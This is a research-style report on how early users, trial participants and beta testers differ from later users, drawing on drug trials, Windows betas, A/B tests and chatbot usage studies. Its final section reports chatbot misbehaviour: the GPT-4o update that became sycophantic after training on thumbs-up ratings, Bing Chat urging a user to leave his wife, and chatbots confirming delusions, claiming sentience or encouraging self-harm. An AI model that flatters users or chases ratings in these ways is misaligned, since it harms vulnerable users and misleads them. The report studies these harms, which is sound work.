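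The participants were about three years younger than the others and had lower rates of nearly every long-term condition. Heart failure affected 14% of participants and 24% of the others, and dementia affected 4% and 10%. The table shows how enrolment falls as the risk of harm rises.

| Position in the range of predicted risk | Monthly risk of a serious event on treatment | Part caused by the drug | Chance of being in a trial |
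|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1.4% | 1.4 points | 0.81% |
| 25th percentile | 2.1% | 1.7 points | 0.73% |
| Median | 3.3% | 2.2 points | 0.58% |
| 75th percentile | 4.7% | 2.9 points | 0.39% |
| 90th percentile | 6.2% | 3.6 points | 0.21% |

Patients at the 90th percentile suffer more than 2.5 times as much harm from the drug as those at the 10th, and are about a quarter as likely to be in a trial. The enrolment figures come from fitting a straight line, which can give impossible values at the extremes, such as a chance below zero. Abaluck and colleagues also ran a logistic regression, which avoids this problem, and its coefficient implies a similar ratio of about 3.8.

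The fourfold gap compares patients near the two ends of the range, and the difference in averages is much smaller. The average predicted risk was 3.1% a month among participants and 3.8% among all the patients a trial was meant to represent. About half of that 0.7-point gap is harm from the drug, so the drugs would add about 2.5 points to the average patient's monthly risk and 2.2 to the average participant's. This is the 15% difference mentioned earlier, which was calculated from unrounded figures. Over twelve months, the difference adds up to 4 extra hospital admissions per 100 patients, which NBER's *Selective Participation in Clinical Trials Biases Estimates of Side Effects* (2026) reports as one in 25. This assumes that the extra harm continues at the same rate all year. Abaluck and colleagues measured it for only three months, and in a broader sample serious events declined after that,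 perhaps partly because patients who reacted badly stopped treatment.

### Why recruiting more people over 75 would not close the gap

The FDA has encouraged cancer trials to enrol more patients aged 75 and over, but most of the selection by risk happens among people of the same age. When Abaluck and colleagues compared only patients of the same age, sex and race, the link between risk and enrolment weakened by only about a fifth. Once their model had data on patients' illnesses and frailty, being older predicted a slightly lower risk of a serious event. A sponsor could therefore meet a target for over-75s and still leave out high-risk younger patients, such as a 68-year-old with failing kidneys. This is why Abaluck and colleagues want regulators to consider predicted risk as well as age.

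The study doesn't settle who is responsible for the skew. A pharmaceutical executive told the team privately that the main cause was companies' reluctance to enroll patients likely to develop complications. If so, we would expect academic trials to look quite different, but the average risk was 3.3% a month in academic trials, 3.1% in industry trials and 3.8% among all patients. Many academic trials receive industry money, which limits the comparison, but it still suggests that doctors and patients would produce a good part of the skew if companies left the choice to them.

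This working paper has not yet been peer-reviewed. It covers only Medicare patients aged 65 and over with any of four cancers, and only harms serious enough to put someone in hospital. The age limit probably makes the gap look smaller than it is, because trials also over-enrol people under 65, who tend to be healthier. The comparison for early-stage cancer may overstate the gap, because it includes patients who would never have taken a drug. But among patients with advanced cancer, all of whom were on drug treatment, enrolment fell with risk just as steeply in proportional terms. More fundamentally, Abaluck and colleagues predicted the harm to trial participants from their medical histories rather than observing it, so the 15% would be wrong if participants respond to drugs differently from other patients with the same conditions.

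### Serious events in trials and in routine care

Hanlon and colleagues' comparison with routine care in Wales counted events that trial participants had, and it left cancer out. Trial staff must report any death, hospital admission or similar event as a serious adverse event whether or not the drug caused it, so the total indicates how ill the participants were to begin with. The median ratio of 0.60 given earlier comes from 483 trials with about 636,000 participants.

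The ratio of actual to expected events was below 1 for 18 of the 21 conditions, and chance was an unlikely explanation for 12 of those. The ratio was lowest for dementia, at 0.27, and was 0.44 for Parkinson's disease and 0.46 for type 2 diabetes. The other three conditions had ratios above 1, but these were so uncertain that the conditions may not be exceptions. The low ratio for dementia is perhaps the least surprising, because a person has to cope with a trial's demands to stay in it. Participants in the dementia trials were also about eight years younger on average than Welsh patients with dementia, but the method accounts for age, so this doesn't explain the ratio.

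Other illnesses explain part of the gap. In the trials with enough data, when Hanlon and colleagues also adjusted for the number of long-term conditions each person had, the ratios moved closer to 1 but mostly stayed below it. Better care inside trials and under-reporting by sponsors might account for some of the remainder, but neither seems likely to explain a ratio below a half. The diabetes results also suggest that trials selected healthier people, because the trials with ratios near 1 tended to be those that had deliberately recruited people with kidney disease or a high risk of heart disease. Better care or under-reporting alone would not explain why those trials differed.

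These low totals do not mean that the trials missed harm from the drugs, only that the participants had less background risk.

### Spironolactone after RALES

The drug spironolactone makes the kidneys hold on to potassium, and too much potassium in the blood can stop the heart. RALES, a large trial published in 1999, showed that adding a low dose to standard treatment substantially reduced deaths among patients with severe heart failure. To limit the potassium risk, the investigators excluded people whose potassium was already high or whose kidneys worked poorly, and they tested participants' blood regularly. Dangerously high potassium was uncommon in the trial.

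In 2004 David Juurlink and colleagues published a study of prescription and hospital records for older patients with heart failure in Ontario, Canada, from before and after RALES. Prescriptions for spironolactone rose steeply once the trial was published. Hospital admissions for high potassium rose with them, and so did deaths among the people admitted. The records didn't show the fall in overall deaths that RALES had led doctors to hope for.

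The patients in Ontario were older and sicker than those in RALES, and poor kidney function, which becomes more common with age, raises the risk of harm from this drug. They were also treated outside a trial, where nobody guarantees that patients get their blood tests on schedule. Juurlink and colleagues compared a whole province before and after a publication, so their figures can't show how many admissions were due to poor kidney function and how many to missed tests. The two probably interacted, because a missed test is most dangerous for a patient whose kidneys are failing.

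The RALES investigators knew the drug could cause high potassium, and they were right to exclude the patients most at risk. The trial's low rate of high potassium applied to patients whom doctors had screened and were monitoring, so it stopped being a good guide once doctors prescribed the drug without screening or monitoring.

### When trial results carry over

Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence, has compared people treated in trials with similar people who received similar treatment outside them, and found broadly similar outcomes. This is good evidence that joining a trial doesn't usually change a patient's outcome. It is weaker evidence that trial results apply to the frail patients whom trials leave out, because the reviewers compared patients who were alike.

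Xavier Orcutt and colleagues (2025) used American health records to re-create 11 important cancer trials among ordinary patients, whom they sorted into low, medium and high risk by their outlook. According to ESMO's summary, patients at low and medium risk survived about as long as the people in the original trials and gained about as much from the drug. High-risk patients did clearly worse and gained less, even when they met the trial's strict entry rules. The study didn't measure side effects, but it suggests that a trial can be a sound guide to a drug's benefits for most patients but not for the sickest.

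Relative effects often vary less between patient groups than absolute ones. In the trials for which Hanlon and colleagues had individual participant data, people with more long-term conditions had more serious events, but the increase was almost the same in the drug and control groups. The ratio between the two increases was 1.02, with a confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.06. Among patients fit enough to enroll, having several illnesses raised risk without making the drugs relatively more dangerous. The trials could not show whether the same holds for patients who did not enroll.

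Fry and colleagues similarly argue, in discussing UK Biobank, that a study can measure the link between a habit and a disease without a representative sample. The smoking figures given earlier partly support this claim.

Sometimes patients tolerate a drug better than the participants in its first trials. People with schizophrenia usually tolerate much higher doses of antipsychotics than healthy volunteers, who may become heavily sedated or faint on a dose that a patient takes every day. A maximum dose based only on healthy volunteers could therefore be too low to help patients, so developers of these drugs often repeat the search for a tolerable dose in patients.

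## How do employees, beta testers and early adopters differ from later users?

Software makers usually have no eligibility rules like those of a drug trial, and they often let anyone who asks into a beta. Early users still differ from later ones, though not always as people expect. The evidence on these differences is good for beta testers, reasonable for A/B tests and chatbot users, and thin for employees.

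### Employees

Companies seldom publish comparisons of their staff with their customers. Stavova, Ukrop and colleagues (2018) point out in *A large-scale comparative study of beta testers and standard users* that even a large company can't reproduce the variety of its customers' hardware and software on its employees' computers.

*Characterizing the Differences Between Pre- and Post- Release Versions of Software* (Li, Kivett and colleagues, 2011) describes how Microsoft used employees to test Windows 7. About 2,000 Windows engineers ran successive unfinished versions of the system. The Windows reliability team used the engineers' crash rate only to compare each version with the one before. Because the engineers' machines and habits stayed much the same, a fall in the rate was a fair estimate of how much the latest fixes had helped. The forecast for customers came from public betas. Google,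 by contrast, seems to have taken an uneventful trial of Buzz among its employees as a sign that the launch would go smoothly too.

### Beta testers

Stavova and colleagues worked with the security software company ESET to compare 77,028 computers running a beta version of its main Windows product in 2015 with 499,142 running the standard version in early 2016. ESET accepts anyone into its beta. Testers get the product early and free in return for reporting bugs and suggesting improvements.

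| | Beta testers | Standard users |
|---|---|---|
| Computers with 32-bit Windows | 35.3% | 34.5% |
| Average age | 33.0 | 35.7 |
| Men aged 31–40 with a college education | 14.2% | 9.5% |
| Own rating of computer skill, out of 6 | 4.46 | 4.18 |
| Installations in Iran | 3.0% | 16.2% |
| Installations in the United States | 2.0% | 10.1% |
| Installations in Mexico | 7.4% | At most 1.7% |

In Stavova and colleagues' study, beta testers tended to have newer versions of Windows than standard users, and more of them were IT technicians, but their hardware was ordinary. If anything, computers with slow processors and little memory were slightly more common among testers. The researchers also sorted every computer by its processor class, memory, Windows version and whether it was 32-bit or 64-bit. Only 52 of the half-million standard users had a combination that no tester had.

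Geography was by far the biggest difference. Only Indonesia, Egypt and Peru were among the ten most common countries for both beta testers and standard users. Testers were concentrated in South America and Europe, while standard users were more likely to live in Asia, Africa or Oceania. Some of this gap may exist because the study covered only installations in English. Perhaps some people in Mexico, for example, tried the beta in English but would have chosen Spanish for the finished product.

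The figures on age, education and skill are less certain than those on hardware, because only about 7% of testers and 5% of standard users answered the questionnaire. Men in their thirties were overrepresented among testers, but the largest proportional gap was the absence of college-educated women in their seventies. There were 109 of these women among the standard users who answered. If testers had resembled standard users, there would have been about 25 among the testers who answered, but there were none.

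Stavova and colleagues conclude that ESET's testers represented its customers reasonably well, and that a large international company can get by with accepting as many testers as possible. Their evidence supports this on coverage, since 77,000 volunteers will include at least one of almost every kind of computer. It doesn't show that the beta caught the faults customers later met, because they compared people and machines, not failures. They also advise smaller companies to be more selective. A skewed beta can alter the product as well as hide its faults. In the 1990s, they report, one software company tested its product at a single customer's site and tailored it so closely to that customer that it couldn't sell it to other institutions.

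### How far the Windows 7 betas were off

Li and colleagues compared failure rates on 24,000 computers running one pre-release version of Windows 7, 34,000 running a later one, and 1.4 million running the version that Microsoft sold. They counted how often applications crashed, applications froze and the whole system crashed during each computer's first seven hours of active use. After allowing for the bugs that Microsoft had fixed in the meantime, they found that the failure rates in the betas differed from the rates after release by about 36% for the earlier version and 89% for the later one, which ran on more computers.

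To find out why, Li and colleagues asked five Microsoft reliability experts which features of a computer or its use might affect failures. Microsoft had data on 18 of the 27 features that the experts named. The table lists the five with the strongest links to failure. (Microsoft withheld the names of the two regional markets, but both use languages with large character sets, such as Chinese.)

| Feature | Failure rates after release | In the betas |
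|---|---|---|
| Number of applications run | 2 to 3.5 times as high for the heaviest users as for light ones | Higher |
| Windows came installed on a new computer | 10% to 48% lower than where users replaced an older Windows themselves | Almost none |
| Market A | 31% to 43% lower than the world average | Fewer computers |
| 64-bit version of Windows | 10% to 28% lower than the 32-bit version | Fewer computers |
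| Market B | More application crashes and freezes, fewer system crashes | More computers |

We would expect nearly all of these differences to make Windows 7 look less reliable in the betas than it would be for customers, because the betas had too many people who ran a lot of software and too few with new, factory-prepared computers. Drug trials usually have the opposite bias because they leave out frail patients. A company that relied on these betas might have delayed a release that was good enough, and could still have missed a harm that mainly affects inexperienced users.

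Microsoft's reliability team was able to correct some of the skew. It sorted the computers into ten clusters by type of use, then counted some beta machines more than once so that each cluster had the same share of the beta as it had after release. Accuracy improved by about 78% for the earlier version and 51% for the later one. If that means the error shrank by those proportions, the later beta was still off by more than 40%.

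Adjusting the data could not make up for the absence of factory-prepared computers, which manufacturers prepare only once Windows is finished, so the team had to leave them out of both sides of the comparison. It also left out the 1% of machines with the most failures, since some pre-release machines run automated tests that can produce many failures quickly. This keeps the average stable, but it also removes any ordinary users who had the most failures. The data came only from consumers who had agreed to share it, whereas many large firms, banks and government agencies have policies against sharing it.

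Li and colleagues call it impractical for Microsoft to choose Windows testers who match its customers, because other companies need early versions to check their own products and people share copies through file-sharing networks.

### The Windows 10 update that deleted files

In October 2018 Microsoft released an update to Windows 10 that deleted some users' documents and photographs. Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) traces the deletions to a fix for an earlier complaint. Windows lets people move a standard folder, such as Documents, to a new location, such as a second drive. After an update in April, some people who had done this complained of an extra, empty copy of the folder. Microsoft wrote code to remove the empty duplicates, but that code, together with another change in how the update was assembled, deleted the old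 folder even when it wasn't empty. Anyone who had changed the folder's location but left files in the old one could lose them.

Microsoft paused the update two days into its release. At that point only people who had clicked "check for updates" could get it, so few users were affected. Microsoft put reports of data loss at 1 in 10,000 installations.

Before its release, Microsoft's October 2018 Windows update went through a large opt-in beta, the Windows Insider programme, whose members file reports in the Feedback Hub app. Insiders had been reporting file deletions for almost three months, according to *Aktualizacja Feedback Hub po October 2018 Update* on the Polish Windows news site CentrumXP, which reproduces a sample of the reports collected by the developer Rafael Rivera. The article suggests that the reports had received too few votes from other testers, or that the form gave testers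 no way to mark a problem as critical. Fortune (2018), citing Engadget, similarly reported that Microsoft's system had not flagged the problem because it seemed to affect only a few people.

The failure was mostly in how Microsoft handled reports, not in who the testers were. The beta included people who lost files, and they reported it in time. A more representative cohort might have produced somewhat more reports, but probably not enough to matter, because the system favoured problems that many testers shared. With ten times as many Insiders, Microsoft would have received about ten times as many reports of lost files but also ten times as many votes for everything else, so a fault that strikes 1 person in 10,000 would have stayed near the bottom of the list.

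The makeup of the tester group may still have played some part. People who install unfinished versions of Windows may do so on a spare computer with no old photographs on it, and so have no losses to report, though this is a guess. OnMSFT's *That Windows 10 October 2018 Update bug wasn't a bug at all* also questions whether one more round of testers would have helped, since the cases were so rare. Microsoft's own remedy was to change how it handled reports. It let testers state in Feedback Hub how severe a problem was, which it expected would help it notice serious faults even when few people reported them.

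Microsoft re-released the Windows 10 update on 13 November 2018, the date of its *Windows 10 Quality approach for a complex ecosystem* (2018). Around that time, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2018), a Microsoft executive named Fortin explained that the company used machine learning to decide which computers should get updates first. If Microsoft detected that a computer might have trouble, it withheld the update until it had solved the problem. This is a sensible way to protect users, but it means that Microsoft selects the first computers partly because they are unlikely to fail, so a low failure rate among them is weak evidence about the computers it held back. Fortin conceded that the process would still miss some problems in a system as varied as Windows.

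### Frequent users enter a short A/B test first

An A/B test can over-represent frequent users even though nobody can volunteer for one, because a company can assign only people who use the product during the test, and frequent users are more likely to do so. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) calls the resulting error heavy-user bias.

They give the example of a website with 200 users. Half visit every day, and the other half have a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test will include all 100 daily users but only about 50 of the others, so daily users make up about two-thirds of the test but only half of the site's users.

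A person who has a chance p of visiting on any day will appear in a test of k days with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For someone who visits on half of all days, this probability is over 99% in a one-week test. For someone who visits about once a month, it is only 38% in a two-week test and 61% in a four-week test.

One common average divides the total effect of a change by the number of users who appeared in the test. This overstates the effect per user, because people who never appeared add nothing to the total but should be included in the number of users. Wang and colleagues show that, when some users hardly ever visit, this bias is roughly proportional to 1/k, where k is the length of the test in days, so doubling the length only halves the error. If users are spread evenly between those who never visit and those who visit daily, a 14-day test misses one in fifteen of them and overstates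 the effect by about 7%.

In simulations by Wang and colleagues, a 14-day test overestimated a true effect of 0.333 by 0.022 on average. The error rose to 0.037 when they added a novelty effect, meaning that users responded more strongly at first. Their proposed correction recalculates the result with each day left out in turn, and uses the changes to estimate what a much longer test would show. It removed nearly all of the first error and about two-thirds of the second. They report that it also worked on real data from several experiments, but give no figures, so the size of heavy-user bias in practice is uncertain.

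The bias can overstate or understate harm. An average like the one above exaggerates a harm per user just as it does a benefit. But if a redesign confuses 4% of occasional visitors the first time they see it and only 1% of daily ones, it would confuse 2.5% of all users of the 200-person website, while a one-day test would show 2%. The test would understate the harm more on a site where most people visit once a month, and those visitors are also the least likely to know how to undo their mistakes.

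Wang and colleagues assume that the new version doesn't change how often people visit, which they say is true of most experiments. But a harmful change could drive people away, and the test would then have less data on the people the change harmed.

### How ChatGPT's users changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a "research preview". It had more than 100 million weekly users after a year and about 700 million by the end of July 2025. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) studied this growth in *How People Use ChatGPT*, using OpenAI's records. Several of them worked at the company, and they used software to classify the messages without people reading them.

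In the first few months after ChatGPT's release, about 80% of weekly users had typically masculine first names. By June 2025 the share was 48%. Chatterji and colleagues checked the first names on about 1.1 million accounts against public lists of names usually given to men or women, including a worldwide dictionary, American Social Security records and lists of Brazilian and Latin American names. They excluded accounts whose names were missing from the lists, marked as ambiguous or classified inconsistently, so both percentages cover only users whose names could be classified.

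Names can't establish any individual's gender. The method misses people who signed up with a false or neutral name, and it probably works less well for languages in which men and women often share names. If the accounts without a usable name had a different balance of men and women, the true shares would differ. Still, the fall in men's share from 80% to 48% is hard to explain by errors in the name lists, since those errors would have to have changed a great deal in two and a half years. The figures are strong evidence that the first users were mostly men, and weaker evidence on whether women now outnumber men.

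Between May 2024 and May 2025, the share of internet users on ChatGPT also rose disproportionately in countries with annual output per person between $10,000 and $40,000. These countries are poorer than the United States or Germany but not among the world's poorest.

The change in what people did with ChatGPT may matter more for safety testing. The share of messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. These messages increased eightfold, from 238 million to 1.9 billion a day, while work messages a little more than tripled. Later arrivals sent a somewhat higher share of non-work messages, but Chatterji and colleagues found that most of the shift came from existing users changing their habits. Among people who had joined by mid-2024, the share of non-work messages closely followed the overall share.

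If a company had studied a perfect sample of ChatGPT's eventual users for a month in 2024, it would still have underestimated how much people would come to use it for personal matters. The difference was in how people used ChatGPT, not in who they were, and it developed slowly. Chatterji and colleagues think usage grew within every group of users partly because the models improved and partly because people gradually found new uses for them.

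### Why Claude's longer-standing users do better

For the March edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of people who use its chatbot Claude, Anthropic (2026) examined a million conversations from one week in February 2026. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had a conversation success rate about 5 percentage points higher than everyone else's.

They also used Claude for different things. For instance, they were 7 points more likely to be using it for work, and their requests took more education to understand. The gap in success might therefore be because they brought Claude easier or better-suited tasks. When Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, the gap shrank to about 3 points. When it also controlled for the Claude model, the purpose of the conversation and the country, the gap was about 4 points.

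Three explanations remain, and Anthropic discusses all of them:

- Learning: people get better at using Claude with practice, so today's newcomers will catch up.
- Self-selection: the people who signed up early were more technical to begin with, and later arrivals may never do as well.
- Survivorship: people who signed up six months ago and got poor results have left, so only the satisfied ones are still there to be counted.

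Anthropic leans towards learning as the explanation because the controls rule out simple versions of the other two explanations. That reasoning is fair for differences in task or country, but a programmer and a novice in the same country can ask for the same thing in very different words. The controls also don't account for people who have left. Following the same users from their first week would be a better test, and Anthropic expects to be able to separate the explanations over time.

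Each explanation implies a different pattern of harm. If people learn, harm will be concentrated in their first weeks, and data from a cohort that has been testing for months will understate it, even if its members were typical when they started. If early users were more skilled from the start, the risk will rise as the product spreads and stay high. If the unsuccessful users have left, some of the harm may already have happened to people who no longer appear in the data.

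Claude itself judged from the text alone whether each conversation had succeeded, so the measure couldn't capture whether the advice worked or the user later regretted following it. Experienced users may also write in ways that make a conversation look successful, such as stating clearly what they want and confirming when they have it. The true gap could easily be larger or smaller than the measured 4 points, and an unsuccessful conversation isn't necessarily harmful.

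### Who is usually missing

Old devices are less under-represented among testers than one would expect. At ESET, slow computers were slightly over-represented among testers, and the Windows 7 betas had too few new computers. Both studies concern Windows, however, and a company that relies on employees with recent, company-issued laptops may well test on too few old devices.

Early cohorts include fewer novices than later users do. ESET's testers were more likely to be IT technicians, and people in the Windows 7 betas ran more software than later customers did. Even if a beta recruits beginners, they are no longer beginners after a few months.

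People who use other languages are often missing from early groups, and some of the faults they encounter can be specific to them. In Li and colleagues' market B, 35% of the software components that crashed did so nowhere else in the world, compared with 25% in market A. A company that ranks faults by worldwide frequency may overlook these, much as Microsoft overlooked the lost files. Recruiting in more countries helps only partly. Anthropic found that in poorer countries where few people use Claude, those who do are often early adopters with technical tasks. They may have little in common with the people who will use it there in five years.

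Minors are absent from any cohort of employees and rare in most other early cohorts. ESET's testers over-represented people aged 21 to 50 and under-represented younger people. The ChatGPT research can't show how minors use the product, because Chatterji and colleagues excluded anyone who gave an age under 18, as well as people who used ChatGPT without logging in. Among adults who gave their age, those aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of the messages, so many 16- and 17-year-olds were probably using it too.

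None of these studies recorded whether users were in distress. The closest figure is the 1.9% of ChatGPT messages that concerned relationships and personal reflection. Chatterji and colleagues call this share fairly small, but at June 2025 volumes it was about 50 million messages a day. Anthropic (2026) tracked daily usage for the June edition of its index and found that personal conversations rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people turned from business correspondence to emotional support and medical questions. A canary release that runs from Tuesday to Thursday will therefore include fewer of these conversations than one that includes a Sunday.

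## Which harms of AI chatbots came to light only after wide release?

Since 2023, people reporting harm from AI chatbots have often belonged to groups that early cohorts lack, such as teenagers and people in a mental health crisis, or have talked to a chatbot for far longer than most testers do. Companies mostly learned of these harms after release, though unrepresentative testers were not always the reason. The evidence includes allegations in lawsuits, correlations, and a few experiments that can show what a chatbot caused.

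### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophantic update to ChatGPT is the best documented of these failures, because OpenAI published a step-by-step account of it. OpenAI trains the model partly by scoring its responses with a set of reward signals and adjusting the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

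The automated evaluations before launch, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. The safety evaluations focused mostly on malicious users, so they were poorly suited to catching a fault in how the model treated ordinary ones. Some of the employees who tested the model by hand were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk for some time. OpenAI weighed a few employees' impressions against the good results from the evaluations and the A/B test, and decided to launch.

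By the Sunday after the rollout, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal monitoring that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B group may well have been unrepresentative. OpenAI has not said how it chose the users or how long the test ran, and short tests over-represent frequent users. But the update changed the model's general manner, so almost any group of users would have encountered the flattery. OpenAI blamed its reliance on short-term feedback, but the length of the test doesn't explain much either, because OpenAI saw the problem within two days of wide release.

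The choice of measurement explains more, because the A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. Good ratings showed that the training had worked but were poor evidence that the replies were good for users.

Research on Claude supports this reading. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude's replies could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. This is a correlation, and users may rate conversations more generously when the subject matters to them.

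The testers who came closest to catching the problem were employees who knew OpenAI's written guidelines for the model, so they could notice when it departed from them. They were also the testers least like ChatGPT's users, and a more representative group would not have had this knowledge.

An unrepresentative test group better explains any serious consequences that the test missed. OpenAI acknowledged that replies that validate doubts or encourage impulsive acts raise mental health concerns, and a small test may include nobody in a state where such replies are dangerous. OpenAI's account is good evidence that the update caused the sycophancy, but nobody has published a measurement of how much the sycophancy harmed users in those few days.

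OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let employees' impressions block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also planned an opt-in testing stage. This would probably attract enthusiasts, so it would not make the cohort more representative, but it could improve measurement because OpenAI wanted direct comments from the volunteers as well as ratings.

### Users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the company's first estimates of how many people use ChatGPT while in serious distress. The table shows how many such people we would expect in a test group chosen at random from all users. The figures for 800 million users come from The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

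| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Expected among 10,000 | Chance that a group of 1,000 has none | Among 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 7 | 50% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 15 | 22% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 15 | 22% | 1.2 million |

These are rough estimates. Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows together would count them more than once. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to find more of the real cases, and false alarms can greatly inflate the estimate when the condition is rare. If the detector wrongly flagged 1 healthy user in 2,000, those errors alone would account for 5 of the 7 people in the first row. The detector will also miss people who describe their distress indirectly.

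More importantly, the table counts people in distress, not people whom ChatGPT harmed. Many of them would have been ill anyway, and the conversation may have helped some of them. Suppose that each week bad replies make things worse for 1% of the users with signs of psychosis or mania. A random group of 10,000 users would then have a 93% chance of including no such case in a given week, and OpenAI would need about 430,000 users for a 95% chance of including at least one. Among 800 million users there would be 5,600 cases a week. The 1% is invented, but at any plausible rate a small test group could easily miss these cases. Even if a case occurred in the group, the company might not recognise it, because a person whose delusions are deepening has no reason to complain.

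Besides the problem of size, OpenAI had not been testing for all three kinds of distress. Its standard safety tests had long covered suicide and self-harm, and in October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies. It also wrote difficult conversations on each subject and used them to score both the current version of GPT-5 and an updated one.

| Subject | Earlier GPT-5: acceptable replies | Updated GPT-5: acceptable replies |
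|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% |

The earlier model did best on the subject OpenAI had been testing for years. This is only a hint, because the three sets may not be equally hard, but we would expect it if the gap lay partly in the tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the new tests around cases its models were getting wrong, so the scores are much worse than performance in normal use. Clinicians who rated the replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, which limits how precise the scores can be.

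Sharma and colleagues measured harmful patterns by conversation instead of by person, using Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them, Claude's replies carried a severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. In 0.048%, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

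About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of distorting beliefs, judgements or actions, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. Engineers who test a chatbot mainly on code would therefore see very little of the problem. The classifiers analysed only the conversations, not what users did afterwards, and Sharma and colleagues think the true number of distorted beliefs is probably higher.

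They also found that risky conversations had become more common in user feedback since late 2024, especially after May 2025. The increase could be due to the new Claude models released that month, a change in who gave feedback, or users' growing trust in AI.

### Heavy users

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a randomised trial on the emotional use of ChatGPT in March 2025, more than two years after the chatbot's release. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

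In a month-long study, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on dependence and compulsive use. The researchers controlled for each person's earlier scores, but this is still a correlation because participants chose how long to talk. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week would probably become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more.

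The trial showed clearly that the chatbot's design affected how long people talked. The text group averaged 4.35 minutes a day, the neutral-voice group 5.56 and the engaging-voice group 6.16. Fang and colleagues also report that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time. That result is less certain because the type of chatbot affected how much time people spent, so groups matched on time are no longer randomized.

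Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did contact with other people. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or the season was responsible. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included a comparison group, with some people assigned to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, and others to an activity without AI. It also cites evidence that a person needs about a week of regular contact to form a relationship with a chatbot, which is longer than some A/B tests run.

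The OpenAI and MIT trial had several weaknesses as a search for serious harm. Its 981 participants averaged 5.32 minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. Most (71.5%) had never used a companion chatbot. At OpenAI's estimated rate, fewer than one of the 981 would have shown signs of psychosis or mania in a typical week, and the questionnaires didn't ask about delusions. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* that the team recruited 2,539 people, so about three in five didn't finish, and we don't know much about them.

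Phang and colleagues studied real use of ChatGPT's voice mode, including about 6,000 of its heaviest users over three months. They used software to detect emotional signals, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection. Most of these heavy users triggered a given signal rarely or never. The top tenth triggered the signals regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. An average over everyone would have made emotional use look negligible.

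### Long conversations

Early Bing Chat showed the public that a chatbot can behave well in short conversations and badly in long ones. Microsoft opened it to people on a waiting list in February 2023. Within days, users were posting hostile or lovelorn replies from the chatbot, and Kevin Roose of the New York Times published a two-hour conversation in which its messages urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could produce replies in a tone it had not intended. It limited people to 5 turns per session and 50 a day, then began relaxing the limits within days. According to Microsoft, only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

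The difference was mainly in how people used the chatbot. Microsoft had built it for search, but some people treated it as entertainment or company. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that nobody could discover such things in a laboratory. That is only partly convincing, since an employee could have talked to Bing for two hours before the launch, as Roose did after it.

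Later cases involved conversations that went on for months. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. That is about 20,600 messages per person, compared with about 300 in the OpenAI and MIT trial. Most of the logs came from GPT-4o. Software that the researchers had checked against their own judgements found signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages and a claim or implication of sentience in 21.2% of the chatbots' messages.

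The researchers also checked by hand the 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed the user towards help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. How often it encouraged violent thoughts towards others is less clear, because the study gives the figure as 17% in one passage and 33% in another.

Moore and colleagues found their participants through a support group for people harmed by chatbots, press coverage and word of mouth, so their sample can't show how common such conversations are, or whether the chatbot started the delusions or joined in with them. In the logs, conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Romance may prolong a conversation, or it may simply appear in those that people already want to continue. Other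 researchers can learn from the logs what to look for, as they do from the reports that doctors publish when a few patients react badly to a drug.

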